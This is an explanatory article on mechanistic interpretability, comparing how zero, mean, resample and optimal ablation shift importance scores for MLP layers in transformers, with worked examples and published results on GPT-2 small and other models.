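# How zero, mean and resample ablation change estimates of MLP importance

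## What is measured when an MLP layer is ablated

Ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a neural network contributes to its output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the chosen part's output with something else, lets the rest of the network continue from there, and records how much the final output changes. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the parts are usually attention heads and MLP layers. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is the feed-forward half of each transformer block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A method that misjudges them therefore misjudges most of the model. Ablation can misjudge them badly, since the same layer may look negligible under one procedure and decisive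 under another.

### Residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probability of each token.

The residual stream is the vector the model keeps at each token position. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. A last linear map, the unembedding, turns the final sum into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many ablation studies use, has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP layer. Newer models use the same layout at a larger scale. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes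 a model with 32 such blocks and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head works out how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there to the stream at the current one. An MLP layer handles each position separately. It takes the vector x at that position and computes

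m(x) = W₂ · GeLU(W₁ · LN(x) + b₁) + b₂

and the stream goes from x to x + m(x). Here LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size; W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights; and GeLU is a fixed curve, close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The numbers that come out of GeLU are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because of the curve, the layer's response to two signals together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason why their method of multiplying weight matrices through a model stops at MLP layers.

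A change to m(x) can affect the prediction by two routes. It can pass straight through the stream to the unembedding, which is the layer's direct effect, or it can change the inputs to later layers and therefore their outputs. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes both routes. The model computes the next-token prediction from the stream at the last position, so an MLP layer's output at an earlier position matters only if a later attention head carries it forward. No attention heads follow the MLP layer in the last block, so its output at earlier positions has no effect on the next-token prediction.

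Researchers often represent a model as a graph, with attention heads, MLP layers and embeddings as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. Measured faithfulness also depends on the kind of ablation.

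### The indirect object identification task

Many of the experiments on ablation use one small task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced together with a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S), and its two occurrences are S1 and S2. Indirect object identification (IOI) therefore means finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice and producing the other. Wang and colleagues generate their prompts from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. They fill the templates with names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from lists of 20. Each of these words is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

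Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are neither name.

Wang and colleagues made comparison prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same templates. Papers call these prompts the ABC distribution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has the grammar of an IOI prompt but no single right answer. Miller and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as the most studied one in any language model. Zhang, Geng and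 colleagues (2026) still use it in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, where they run it under three kinds of ablation to see whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes.

The indirect object identification (IOI) task is biased toward attention heads because solving it requires moving information about names between positions, which only heads can do. Wang and colleagues chose to study the heads for that reason, and all 26 components of their circuit are heads. A small score for an MLP layer on IOI is therefore weak evidence of how much that layer matters on a task such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the model has to supply a fact that the prompt does not contain.

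### Why a layer has no "off" value

An MLP layer acts on the residual stream only by adding to it, so leaving the layer out is the same as adding a vector of zeros. However, the later layers were not trained to work without this layer's contribution. If the layer adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector as a fixed offset, and zero ablation removes that offset along with the rest of the layer's output. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value for this reason, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. Removing a large vector also changes the length of the sum, so layer normalisation rescales everything else in the stream.

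Mean ablation replaces a layer's output with its average, which keeps the fixed offset. But Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) note in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* that an average need not resemble any output the component produces. Suppose a layer's outputs fall into two clusters, one for prompts about people and one for prompts about places. Their average lies in the empty space between the clusters, and training did not determine how later layers respond to a vector from there. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the layer's actual output on another prompt, but that output carries information about the other prompt.

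Every ablation replaces the layer's output to the residual stream with another value, and that value can itself do damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of true information about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value leads later layers to treat the input as a different one, or combines with the rest of the stream into something that never occurred in training. Researchers who ask how much a layer matters usually want to know about deletion, but the measured effect includes both.

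That number, the importance score, is a difference:

importance = performance with the component replaced − performance with nothing replaced

The sign of the importance score depends on the performance measure. Li and Janson use a loss, where higher is worse, so an important component gets a large positive score. With a measure where higher is better, the same component gets a negative score, and many papers drop the minus sign and report the size of the fall. The standard of comparison also varies. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's predictions rather than with the correct answers. By that standard, a layer that causes errors counts as important because replacing it changes the model's predictions, even if it improves them.

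### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Three measures of performance are common. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, on IOI usually logit(IO) − logit(S). The probability measure is simply the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution of the ablated model, Q, with that of the full model, P:

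KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart.

An invented model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", and "Mary" is the correct one. The table gives the model's logits with no layer replaced, with only MLP layer A replaced, and with only MLP layer B replaced.

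| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Layer A replaced | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Layer B replaced | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Layer A is important and layer B does nothing when measured by logit difference, but layer B matters more by either of the other measures. This is because layer B had raised the logits of both names by two, which helped the model predict that a name comes next but not which name.

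Whether layer B should count depends on the question. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that it should not count as part of the IOI mechanism, and they recommend logit difference because it cancels such contributions. The drawback for a study of MLP layers is that a layer whose only effect on these prompts is to make names likely will score zero, and a reader may take the zero to mean that the layer does nothing.

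Another advantage of logit difference is that each vector a layer adds to the stream shifts it by a fixed amount, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that two extra logits may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the altered prompt left the original correct name with an average probability of 0.03, so a component that works against the right answer could lower it by 0.03 at most. One such attention head showed up under logit difference and KL divergence but not under probability.

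Logit difference can mislead because it rises equally whether the correct answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. On a prompt where the model strongly favours the wrong answer, almost any indiscriminate damage will look like an improvement. KL divergence reflects every change in the output distribution, including many unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since this adds little computation to running the model, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

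### The three runs of activation patching

When the replacement comes from another prompt, the method is called activation patching and takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt under study, such as the one about Mary and John above. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt that lacks or changes the relevant information, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". In the patched run, the model processes one of these two prompts again, but the chosen component's output is replaced with the output saved from the other prompt's run.

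Noising patches a component's corrupted output into a run on the clean prompt to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising patches a component's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt to see whether the behaviour returns. Zhang and Nanda's experiments use denoising, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. Like noising, zero and mean ablation overwrite a component's output in a clean run, but they don't use a corrupted prompt.

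With two reference runs available, researchers usually normalise the logit difference (LD):

normalised LD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A normalised value of 1 means clean performance and 0 means corrupted performance. Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 3, the corrupted run gives −3 because the names have changed roles, and patching one MLP layer's corrupted output into the clean run gives 1. The normalised value is (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.67, so the patch removed a third of the gap. A value near 1 means the layer is unimportant in a noising experiment like this one, but in a denoising experiment it means the layer restores the behaviour by itself.

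The corrupted prompt's logit difference also appears in the denominator. With an ABC prompt instead, on which the model prefers neither Mary nor John, that difference would be about 0, and a patched value of 1 would normalise to 0.33. So two studies could measure the same patched logit difference and report very different fractions.

### The choices behind a score

Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven published studies on six points and found that no two matched on all six. The main decisions in measuring an MLP layer are listed below in the order they usually come up.

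1. The replacement value. Zeros, an average, the layer's output on another input and a constant found by training all remove different things.
2. The corrupted input, if the replacement needs one. An experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, go so far as to say that this input largely defines the task.
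3. The granularity, meaning how much to replace at once: several layers, one layer, one position, one connection or one neuron. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when they knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, and that it failed when they knocked out all of those layers together.
4. The direction, noising or denoising.
5. The object of the test. A researcher can replace one layer and leave the rest of the model intact, or replace everything outside a proposed circuit, in which case the MLP layers may be inside the circuit, outside it, or exempt from ablation altogether.

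## What zeros, averages and resampled outputs each remove

To ablate an MLP layer, a researcher replaces its output and measures the change in performance. Replacing the output with zeros removes everything the layer adds to the residual stream. Replacing it with an average or with an output from another prompt removes only part of that contribution, and which part depends on how the average is computed or the other prompt is chosen.

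### Formulas for the five replacements

A(x) is the layer's output on prompt x, and M(x, a) is the model's prediction on x when a researcher overwrites that output with a. Both A(x) and a contain one vector per token position. The unmodified model's prediction is M(x, A(x)), or M(x) for short.

| Ablation | Prediction | Information deleted | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | Everything the layer adds, including any part that is the same on every prompt | None |
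| Mean | M(x, μ), where μ is the average of A over a reference set | Whatever varies within the reference set | Whatever the prompts in the set have in common |
| Random resample | M(x, A(x′)), with x′ drawn independently of x | The link between the output and this prompt | The common part, and the usual spread of outputs around it |
| Paired resample | M(x, A(π(x))), where π(x) is a prompt matched to x | The details in which the two prompts differ | Everything the two prompts share |
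| Optimal | M(x, a*), where a* is the best constant | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | A constant, chosen to harm the model least |

The best constant, a*, is the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))], where E is the average over prompts X and the loss L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the intact one. Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, use KL divergence for L. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

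The information that mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would still encode that a name is repeated. A component that only detects the repetition would then look useless. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. Similarly, an average over Python-only prompts keeps whatever a layer adds to mark the text as Python.

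Prompts of different lengths complicate the averaging. Li and Janson compute a separate mean at each token position over 20,000 prompts. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own output, and replacing the output with the mean removes nothing. They therefore use a single mean for all the late positions that only some prompts reach. When they ablate with zeros, they also leave the first position unchanged. It holds a padding token that is the same on every prompt, so the layer's output there carries no information about the input. But attention heads may attend to that position when no other token stands out, so zeroing it could cause damage unrelated to the prompt.

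Papers use the name "resample ablation" for both the random and the paired kind. In *Causal scrubbing*, the replacement comes from a randomly selected input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term for patching from a corrupted version of the prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) use it in a third way, for resampling from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text.

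Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, random resample and optimal ablation are total. Paired resample ablation is partial because the matched prompt depends on the original, so the replacement may retain some of the information the researcher meant to remove.

### Example (a): a signal on top of a constant

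Three invented examples show how much the scores can differ. In each, the MLP layer adds one number, m, to the residual stream, and a fixed function, the reader, stands in for all the later layers. The reader turns m into a margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the only alternative. The loss on a prompt is the negative log probability of the correct answer, which equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

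In example (a), the layer adds 10 + t. The signal t is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and its sign determines which of two answers is correct. The reader subtracts the constant 10 and uses the remainder, so the margin is t × (m − 10). With the layer intact, the margin is 1 on every prompt.

| Replacement for m | Margin when t = +1 | Margin when t = −1 | Average loss | Rise in loss |
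|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 |
| Mean (10) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.380 |
| Random resample (9 or 11) | −1 or 1 | 1 or −1 | 0.813 | 0.500 |
| Paired resample, opposite t | −1 | −1 | 1.313 | 1.000 |
| Zero | −10 | 10 | 5.000 | 4.687 |

The best constant is also 10, so optimal ablation gives the same result as mean ablation.

Under mean ablation, the reader receives no signal and splits its probability evenly. Random resampling leaves t unchanged half of the time and reverses it the other half, and the reversals hurt performance more than a neutral value would. Under zero ablation, the reader still subtracts 10 and is left with −10, a signal ten times stronger than any the layer produces. The model then gives nearly all its probability to the same answer on every prompt, which is right for half of them and wrong for the rest. More than nine tenths of the zero-ablation score therefore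 comes from removing the constant, which carried no information about the prompt.

Averaging the margin instead of the loss would hide these differences. Mean, random resample and zero ablation each lower the average margin from 1 to 0, since the −10s and +10s that zero ablation produces cancel in the average. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a related failure, in which resampling does not expose a false hypothesis because its effects cancel across the dataset.

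Suppose the loss is squared error and the downstream reader passes the layer's output on unchanged. Let μ be the output's mean and σ² its variance. Replacing the output with its mean gives a score of σ². Replacing it with a random draw gives 2σ², because the original and the replacement both vary. Replacing it with zero gives σ² + μ². In example (a), μ is 10 and σ² is 1, so the three scores are 1, 2 and 101. The zero-ablation score includes both the variance and the squared mean, and the squared mean can be much larger.

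The same reasoning applies to averages over small reference sets. Replacing an output with its mean over n random prompts gives an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/n), which equals the error from random resampling when n is 1 and approaches the error from using the true mean as n grows. Miller and colleagues found a matching pattern when they ablated everything outside the IOI circuit. The circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts, and it was lower when they resampled from ABC prompts than when they used the mean. The difference between resampling and using the mean was statistically significant only for whole components, not for single connections.

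In example (a), random resampling gives a higher loss than mean ablation, and this follows from a general rule. Let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when a researcher sets m to a. Mean ablation gives a loss of g(10), which is 0.693. Random resampling gives the average of g(9) and g(11), which are both 0.813. If the reader is linear in m and the loss is a convex function of the reader's output, then g is also convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is never lower than its value at their average, so random resampling must then give at least as high a loss as mean ablation.

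KL divergence and log loss are both convex in the logits, so the condition that matters in practice is that the computation after the MLP layer is linear. The last block's MLP layer comes close to meeting this condition because only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow it. An early layer does not, because its output passes through many later attention heads and MLP layers.

### Examples (b) and (c): a pure constant, and a reader that squares

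In example (b), the layer adds exactly 10 on every prompt and another component supplies t. The reader again subtracts 10, so the margin is t × (m + t − 10), which is 1 when nothing is replaced. Mean, random resample, paired resample and optimal ablation all replace the layer's output with the same 10, so they give a score of zero. Zero ablation changes the margins to −9 and 11 and raises the average loss by 4.187.

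*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a trained model with a first attention layer much like this. Replacing that layer's output with its mean over 1,000 samples raised the model's mean squared error from 0.0001 to only 0.0002. The layer works mostly as a fixed offset, so its zero-ablation score would be a poor measure of what it computes from the input. Some MLP layers in real models also have a large constant output.

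In example (c), the layer adds +1 or −1 equally often, and the reader squares this value, so the margin is m². The average output is 0, so zero and mean ablation are the same here. Both reduce the margin from 1 to 0 and raise the loss by 0.380. Random and paired resampling replace each output with +1 or −1, so the square stays at 1 and the loss does not change. The rule from example (a) fails because squaring makes g non-convex: g is 0.313 at −1 and +1, but 0.693 at 0.

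Real models contain components that read the stream this way. Layer normalisation computes the size of the stream from the squares of its entries, and the average of many vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than a typical vector among them. Replacing an MLP's output with its mean can therefore change the size of the stream when a resampled output would not.

The best constant in example (c) is +1 or −1, which gives an optimal ablation score of zero when the ablated model is compared with the intact model's predictions. If it were compared with the correct answers instead, a constant of 5 would do better than the intact layer, and the layer's score would be negative. Li and Janson measure against the intact model's predictions, so their scores can't be negative, because no ablated model can match those predictions better than the intact model does.

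### Deletion, spoofing and the lowest possible score

In these examples, we can exactly separate Li and Janson's two sources of damage, deletion and spoofing. Mean ablation in example (a) scores 0.380, and the reader then behaves as it would with no information about t, so the whole score is deletion. Random resampling deletes the same information but scores 0.500, so 0.120 of its score is spoofing. For zero ablation, the spoofing part is 4.307. The swap to the opposite t deletes no information, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover t by reversing the sign. Its whole score of 1.000 is therefore spoofing.

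Li and Janson give a more extreme example. A classifier receives one of two inputs, x and x′, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It gives probability 1 to the first label on x and to the second label on x′. Without the component's information, a reasonable prediction would give each label probability 0.5, and its KL divergence from the original prediction would be ln 2, about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output for x′ while the classifier processes x, the classifier gives probability 1 to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

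Such a swap can mislead the model even when every value in it occurs in normal use. Spoofing can also occur when components' outputs contradict each other. On an IOI prompt, the replaced layer's output might indicate that Charlie is the repeated name while the attention heads' outputs still indicate John.

An MLP layer's output is a fixed function of the stream vector it receives, so pairing the same vector with almost any other output creates a combination that the intact model could never produce. Li and Janson argue that changing any component of a network produces an unfamiliar state, because the components are so closely related. The common objection that an ablation takes the model "out of distribution", into states that did not occur in training, would therefore apply to every ablation. Some of these states are harmless, because later layers respond to the replacement exactly as they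 would to the original.

To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson define a component's importance by how well the model could have performed without it. Optimal ablation measures this in the sense that no other total ablation can give a lower score, which can be proved in three steps.

1. Let g(a) be the average loss over prompts when the researcher sets the component's output to the constant a. By definition, a* is the value at which g is lowest.
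2. Every total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution that does not depend on the prompt. For zero and mean ablation, the distribution is a single value. Because of this independence, the method's average loss is the average of g over that distribution.
3. An average of g cannot be lower than the minimum of g. The method's loss is therefore at least g(a*), the loss under optimal ablation.

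If zero ablation gives a higher score than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing, because the constant a* gives the model no more information about the prompt than zero does. The optimal score may still include some spoofing, since no constant is neutral when every value a component can take conveys specific information to later layers. The proof does not cover paired resampling, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

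Mean ablation is a special case of optimal ablation under restrictive assumptions. Suppose that replacing a component's output A with a constant a makes the model's output W·a + b, where the matrix W is independent of A, and that the loss is the squared distance from the original output. The average loss is then E‖W(a − A)‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives E[WᵀW](a − E[A]) = 0, which a = E[A] solves. The mean is therefore the best constant when downstream computation is linear and the loss is squared error. In example (c), however, the mean is the worst constant between −1 and +1. Li and Janson note that most downstream computation is highly nonlinear, so the mean may be an arbitrarily poor choice.

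### Scores for 156 components of GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI, one at a time, using six different replacements. They scored each ablation by KL divergence. The sixth replacement is a mean over altered prompts instead of the original ones. The altered prompts keep the original sentence and change only the names.

| Ablation | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this score, median component | Rank correlation with paired resampling |
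|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired resample | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The averages for zero, random resample and mean ablation are in the same order as in example (a). For the median component, roughly nine tenths of the zero-ablation score and two thirds of the mean-ablation score come from spoofing. Treating these scores as the value of the information in a component would therefore overstate that value several times.

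The rank correlations measure how closely two methods agree on the order of the components' importance, regardless of the size of the scores. Li and Janson use paired resampling as the reference because matched prompts share most of their tokens, which makes the replacement less likely to contradict the rest of the stream. Optimal ablation agrees with it most closely and zero ablation least. This supports optimal ablation only to the extent that paired resampling is a reliable reference, and Li and Janson think optimal ablation may be the better measure. They point out in their slides that paired resampling removes less information than optimal ablation but still raises the loss more, so the additional loss must come from spoofing.

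However, the two methods nearly agree on half of the 156 components, where the optimal score is at least 88.9% of the paired score. The large gap between the averages, 0.0296 and 0.0035, must therefore come almost entirely from the other half.

MLP layers make up only 12 of the 156 components, and Li and Janson give no separate figures for them. The medians mostly describe attention heads, on a task that depends mainly on heads. The theory applies equally to MLP layers, but these numbers do not show that spoofing accounts for nine tenths of an MLP layer's zero-ablation score in GPT-2 small.

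Random resampling scores poorly here partly because the IOI prompts vary in wording. A prompt that begins "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone" may receive outputs from one that begins "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument", so almost every position holds a different word. Li and Janson compare this with the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Those prompts all share one template, and random resampling does relatively little damage. Heavy damage from random resampling can thus reflect differences in wording that are irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

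### When the choice changes the result in other models

The size of a component's average output predicts fairly well whether zero and mean ablation will agree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the units that respond most to grammatical errors in several language models. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Because many published ablation studies use GPT-2, disagreement between zero and mean ablation may seem more common than it is.

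*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another case in which zero and mean ablation nearly agree. Removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. For heads that matter this much under both methods, the choice of replacement hardly affects the conclusion.

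The choice of ablation method had more effect in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which removed both heads and MLP layers to make smaller models for particular tasks. Under zero ablation, more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance. The paper attributes this to the removal of irrelevant components disturbing relevant ones in later layers, which is the same effect as spoofing.

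Paired resampling can also lower accuracy far more than mean ablation does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to language tasks, then ablated them with each method. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points under paired resampling and by 6.2 under mean ablation, so the estimate of how much the neurons matter was about three times larger with paired resampling. Accuracy on tasks from other domains fell by less than a point with either method, so both supported the conclusion that the neurons are specialised.

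This is the reverse of Li and Janson's ranking, in which mean ablation had a larger effect than paired resampling. Example (a) suggests one reason the order can change. Resampling from a matched prompt with the opposite answer has an effect of 1.000, but the effect would be only 0.380 with a matched prompt on which neither answer is right and the layer adds a plain 10. The effect of paired resampling depends on whether the altered prompt removes the answer or supplies a rival one.

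Pochinkov and colleagues, much like Li and Janson, divide the damage from ablation into lost information and added noise. They suppose that each neuron has a resting value, usually near zero, and that noise increases as the replacement moves away from it. They propose peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. When they replaced half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, the share of correctly predicted tokens fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. Resampling from random or generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. But when they replaced 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

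They left MLP neurons out because the activation function favours positive values, which makes the analysis harder. A GeLU neuron that is inactive on most prompts and strongly active on a few has a positive mean, even though its output is usually near zero. Zero ablation turns it off, while mean ablation turns it slightly on for every prompt. So the case against zero ablation is weaker for a single MLP neuron than for the output of a whole MLP layer, which sums the contributions of thousands of neurons and a bias.

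### The dispute over the right replacement

Much of the disagreement about ablation is about which question to ask. Zero ablation is defensible when a researcher wants to know what it would take to build a behaviour from nothing. The constant in example (b) is then part of the answer, since a model without it would fail. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, so it would not count an MLP layer's contribution to making names likely on every IOI prompt. Miller and colleagues generalise the point in a post on their work, where they say that the type of ablation determines the task that researchers require a circuit to perform.

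For most other purposes, few authors defend zero ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation "slightly more principled". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* acknowledges that zero is arbitrary but uses it for its main experiments, then repeats them with the mean over corrupted inputs as a check.

*Causal scrubbing* argues against both zero and mean ablation and favors random resampling, partly because replacing activations with a constant can distort measured performance in either direction. It gives the example of a model that predicts a number and predicts too high whenever a certain module is at its average value. Mean ablation makes the module look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low. The module may be doing nothing relevant in either case.

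*Causal scrubbing* gives another example, in which a model normally uses modules M1 and M2 but learned during training to switch to a backup, M3, whenever M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of M2 then does almost no damage, so M2 looks irrelevant. Random resampling does considerable damage, because the model continues to rely on M2 and receives false information from it. *Causal scrubbing* counts this in favour of resampling, since the model does use M2. Li and Janson, however, ask how well the model can perform without M2, and the low score answers that correctly. *Causal scrubbing*'s view is the better one for explaining how the model normally works, and Li and Janson's is better for finding out what could be removed from it.

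Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend paired prompts, because a researcher can vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that track which leader is in the prompt, but not components that make the answer a country, which behave alike on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda also expect paired prompts to push the model less far out of distribution.

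The main objection to resampling, random or paired, is that it pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. The 0.500 in example (a) includes loss from confidently following a false signal, as well as from lacking a true one. A researcher can avoid part of this by running each prompt with many random replacements and averaging the predicted probabilities before computing the loss. In example (a), the average probability of the correct answer is then 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.380 instead of 0.500, the same as under mean ablation. In examples (b) and (c), the rise stays at zero. This procedure avoids the errors of both zero and mean ablation in these three cases, but it needs many runs per prompt.

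Paired prompts are also hard to construct for some behaviours. To study negation, one might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so patching would put the output for "a" where the output for "city" belongs. Li and Janson describe similar problems with sentence order and with misspelled words, which split into different tokens. They see this as a reason to prefer optimal ablation, which can use a single constant at every position and needs no matched prompt. They have also applied optimal ablation to factual recall.

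Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. It requires training a constant for each component, and that constant may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms.

A trained constant can also encode which answer is more common. Suppose t in example (a) is +1 on nine prompts out of ten, and a researcher trains the constant against the correct answers. The best constant is then about 12.2, which the layer never outputs, and it makes the model strongly favour the common answer. The loss rises by only 0.012, compared with 0.138 under the mean of 10.8. The layer looks almost unimportant because the data are unbalanced, although it still determines the answer on every prompt. Training the constant to match the intact model's predictions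 instead, as Li and Janson do, brings it back to about 10.8.

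## MLP layers whose output is mostly constant or mostly set by the current token

Zero and mean ablation gave very different scores for the invented layer that added exactly 10 on every prompt, and some real MLP layers come close to behaving this way. In many language models, an early MLP layer writes a few enormous values at the first token, and those values hardly change from prompt to prompt. The output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer varies a great deal, but mostly with the token at the current position. Replacing that output with an average over different tokens does severe damage, while resampling it from a prompt with the same token at that position does almost none.

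### How massive activations arise

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, coined the term "massive activation" for a value in the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When they ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the stream at a middle layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. All four were in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, massive activations appeared only at the first token.

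The values are also nearly constant. Over 100 long texts, the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the next largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. A typical value in the same stream averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values in Llama 2 7B to the MLP layer of the second block. MLP layers in Llama models compute two linear functions of their input and multiply the results, so they can act as squaring devices. For the affected dimensions, the output is approximately

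λ · (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction of length 1 that these dimensions nearly share, and λ is unusually large. In this model h has length 64, so an input pointing exactly along s produces 4,096λ. An input with a cosine of 0.1 to s produces only 41λ.

The first token's vector points along s because the token has no earlier tokens to attend to. It attends only to itself, so the attention layer reduces to one fixed linear map, which turns the vector towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The vectors at full stops and line breaks also turn towards s, because early attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the position itself.

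Later layers contribute hundreds of times less to these dimensions, so the values persist until a layer near the end adds their negatives. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP layer in block 31 of 32 does this. Zero-ablating a middle MLP layer therefore leaves the massive activations almost intact, but zero-ablating the MLP layer in block 2 removes them.

### Why later layers depend on them

Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token contains useful information for that head. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink's contribution to a head's output is nearly the same at every position and on every input, which makes it a constant offset.

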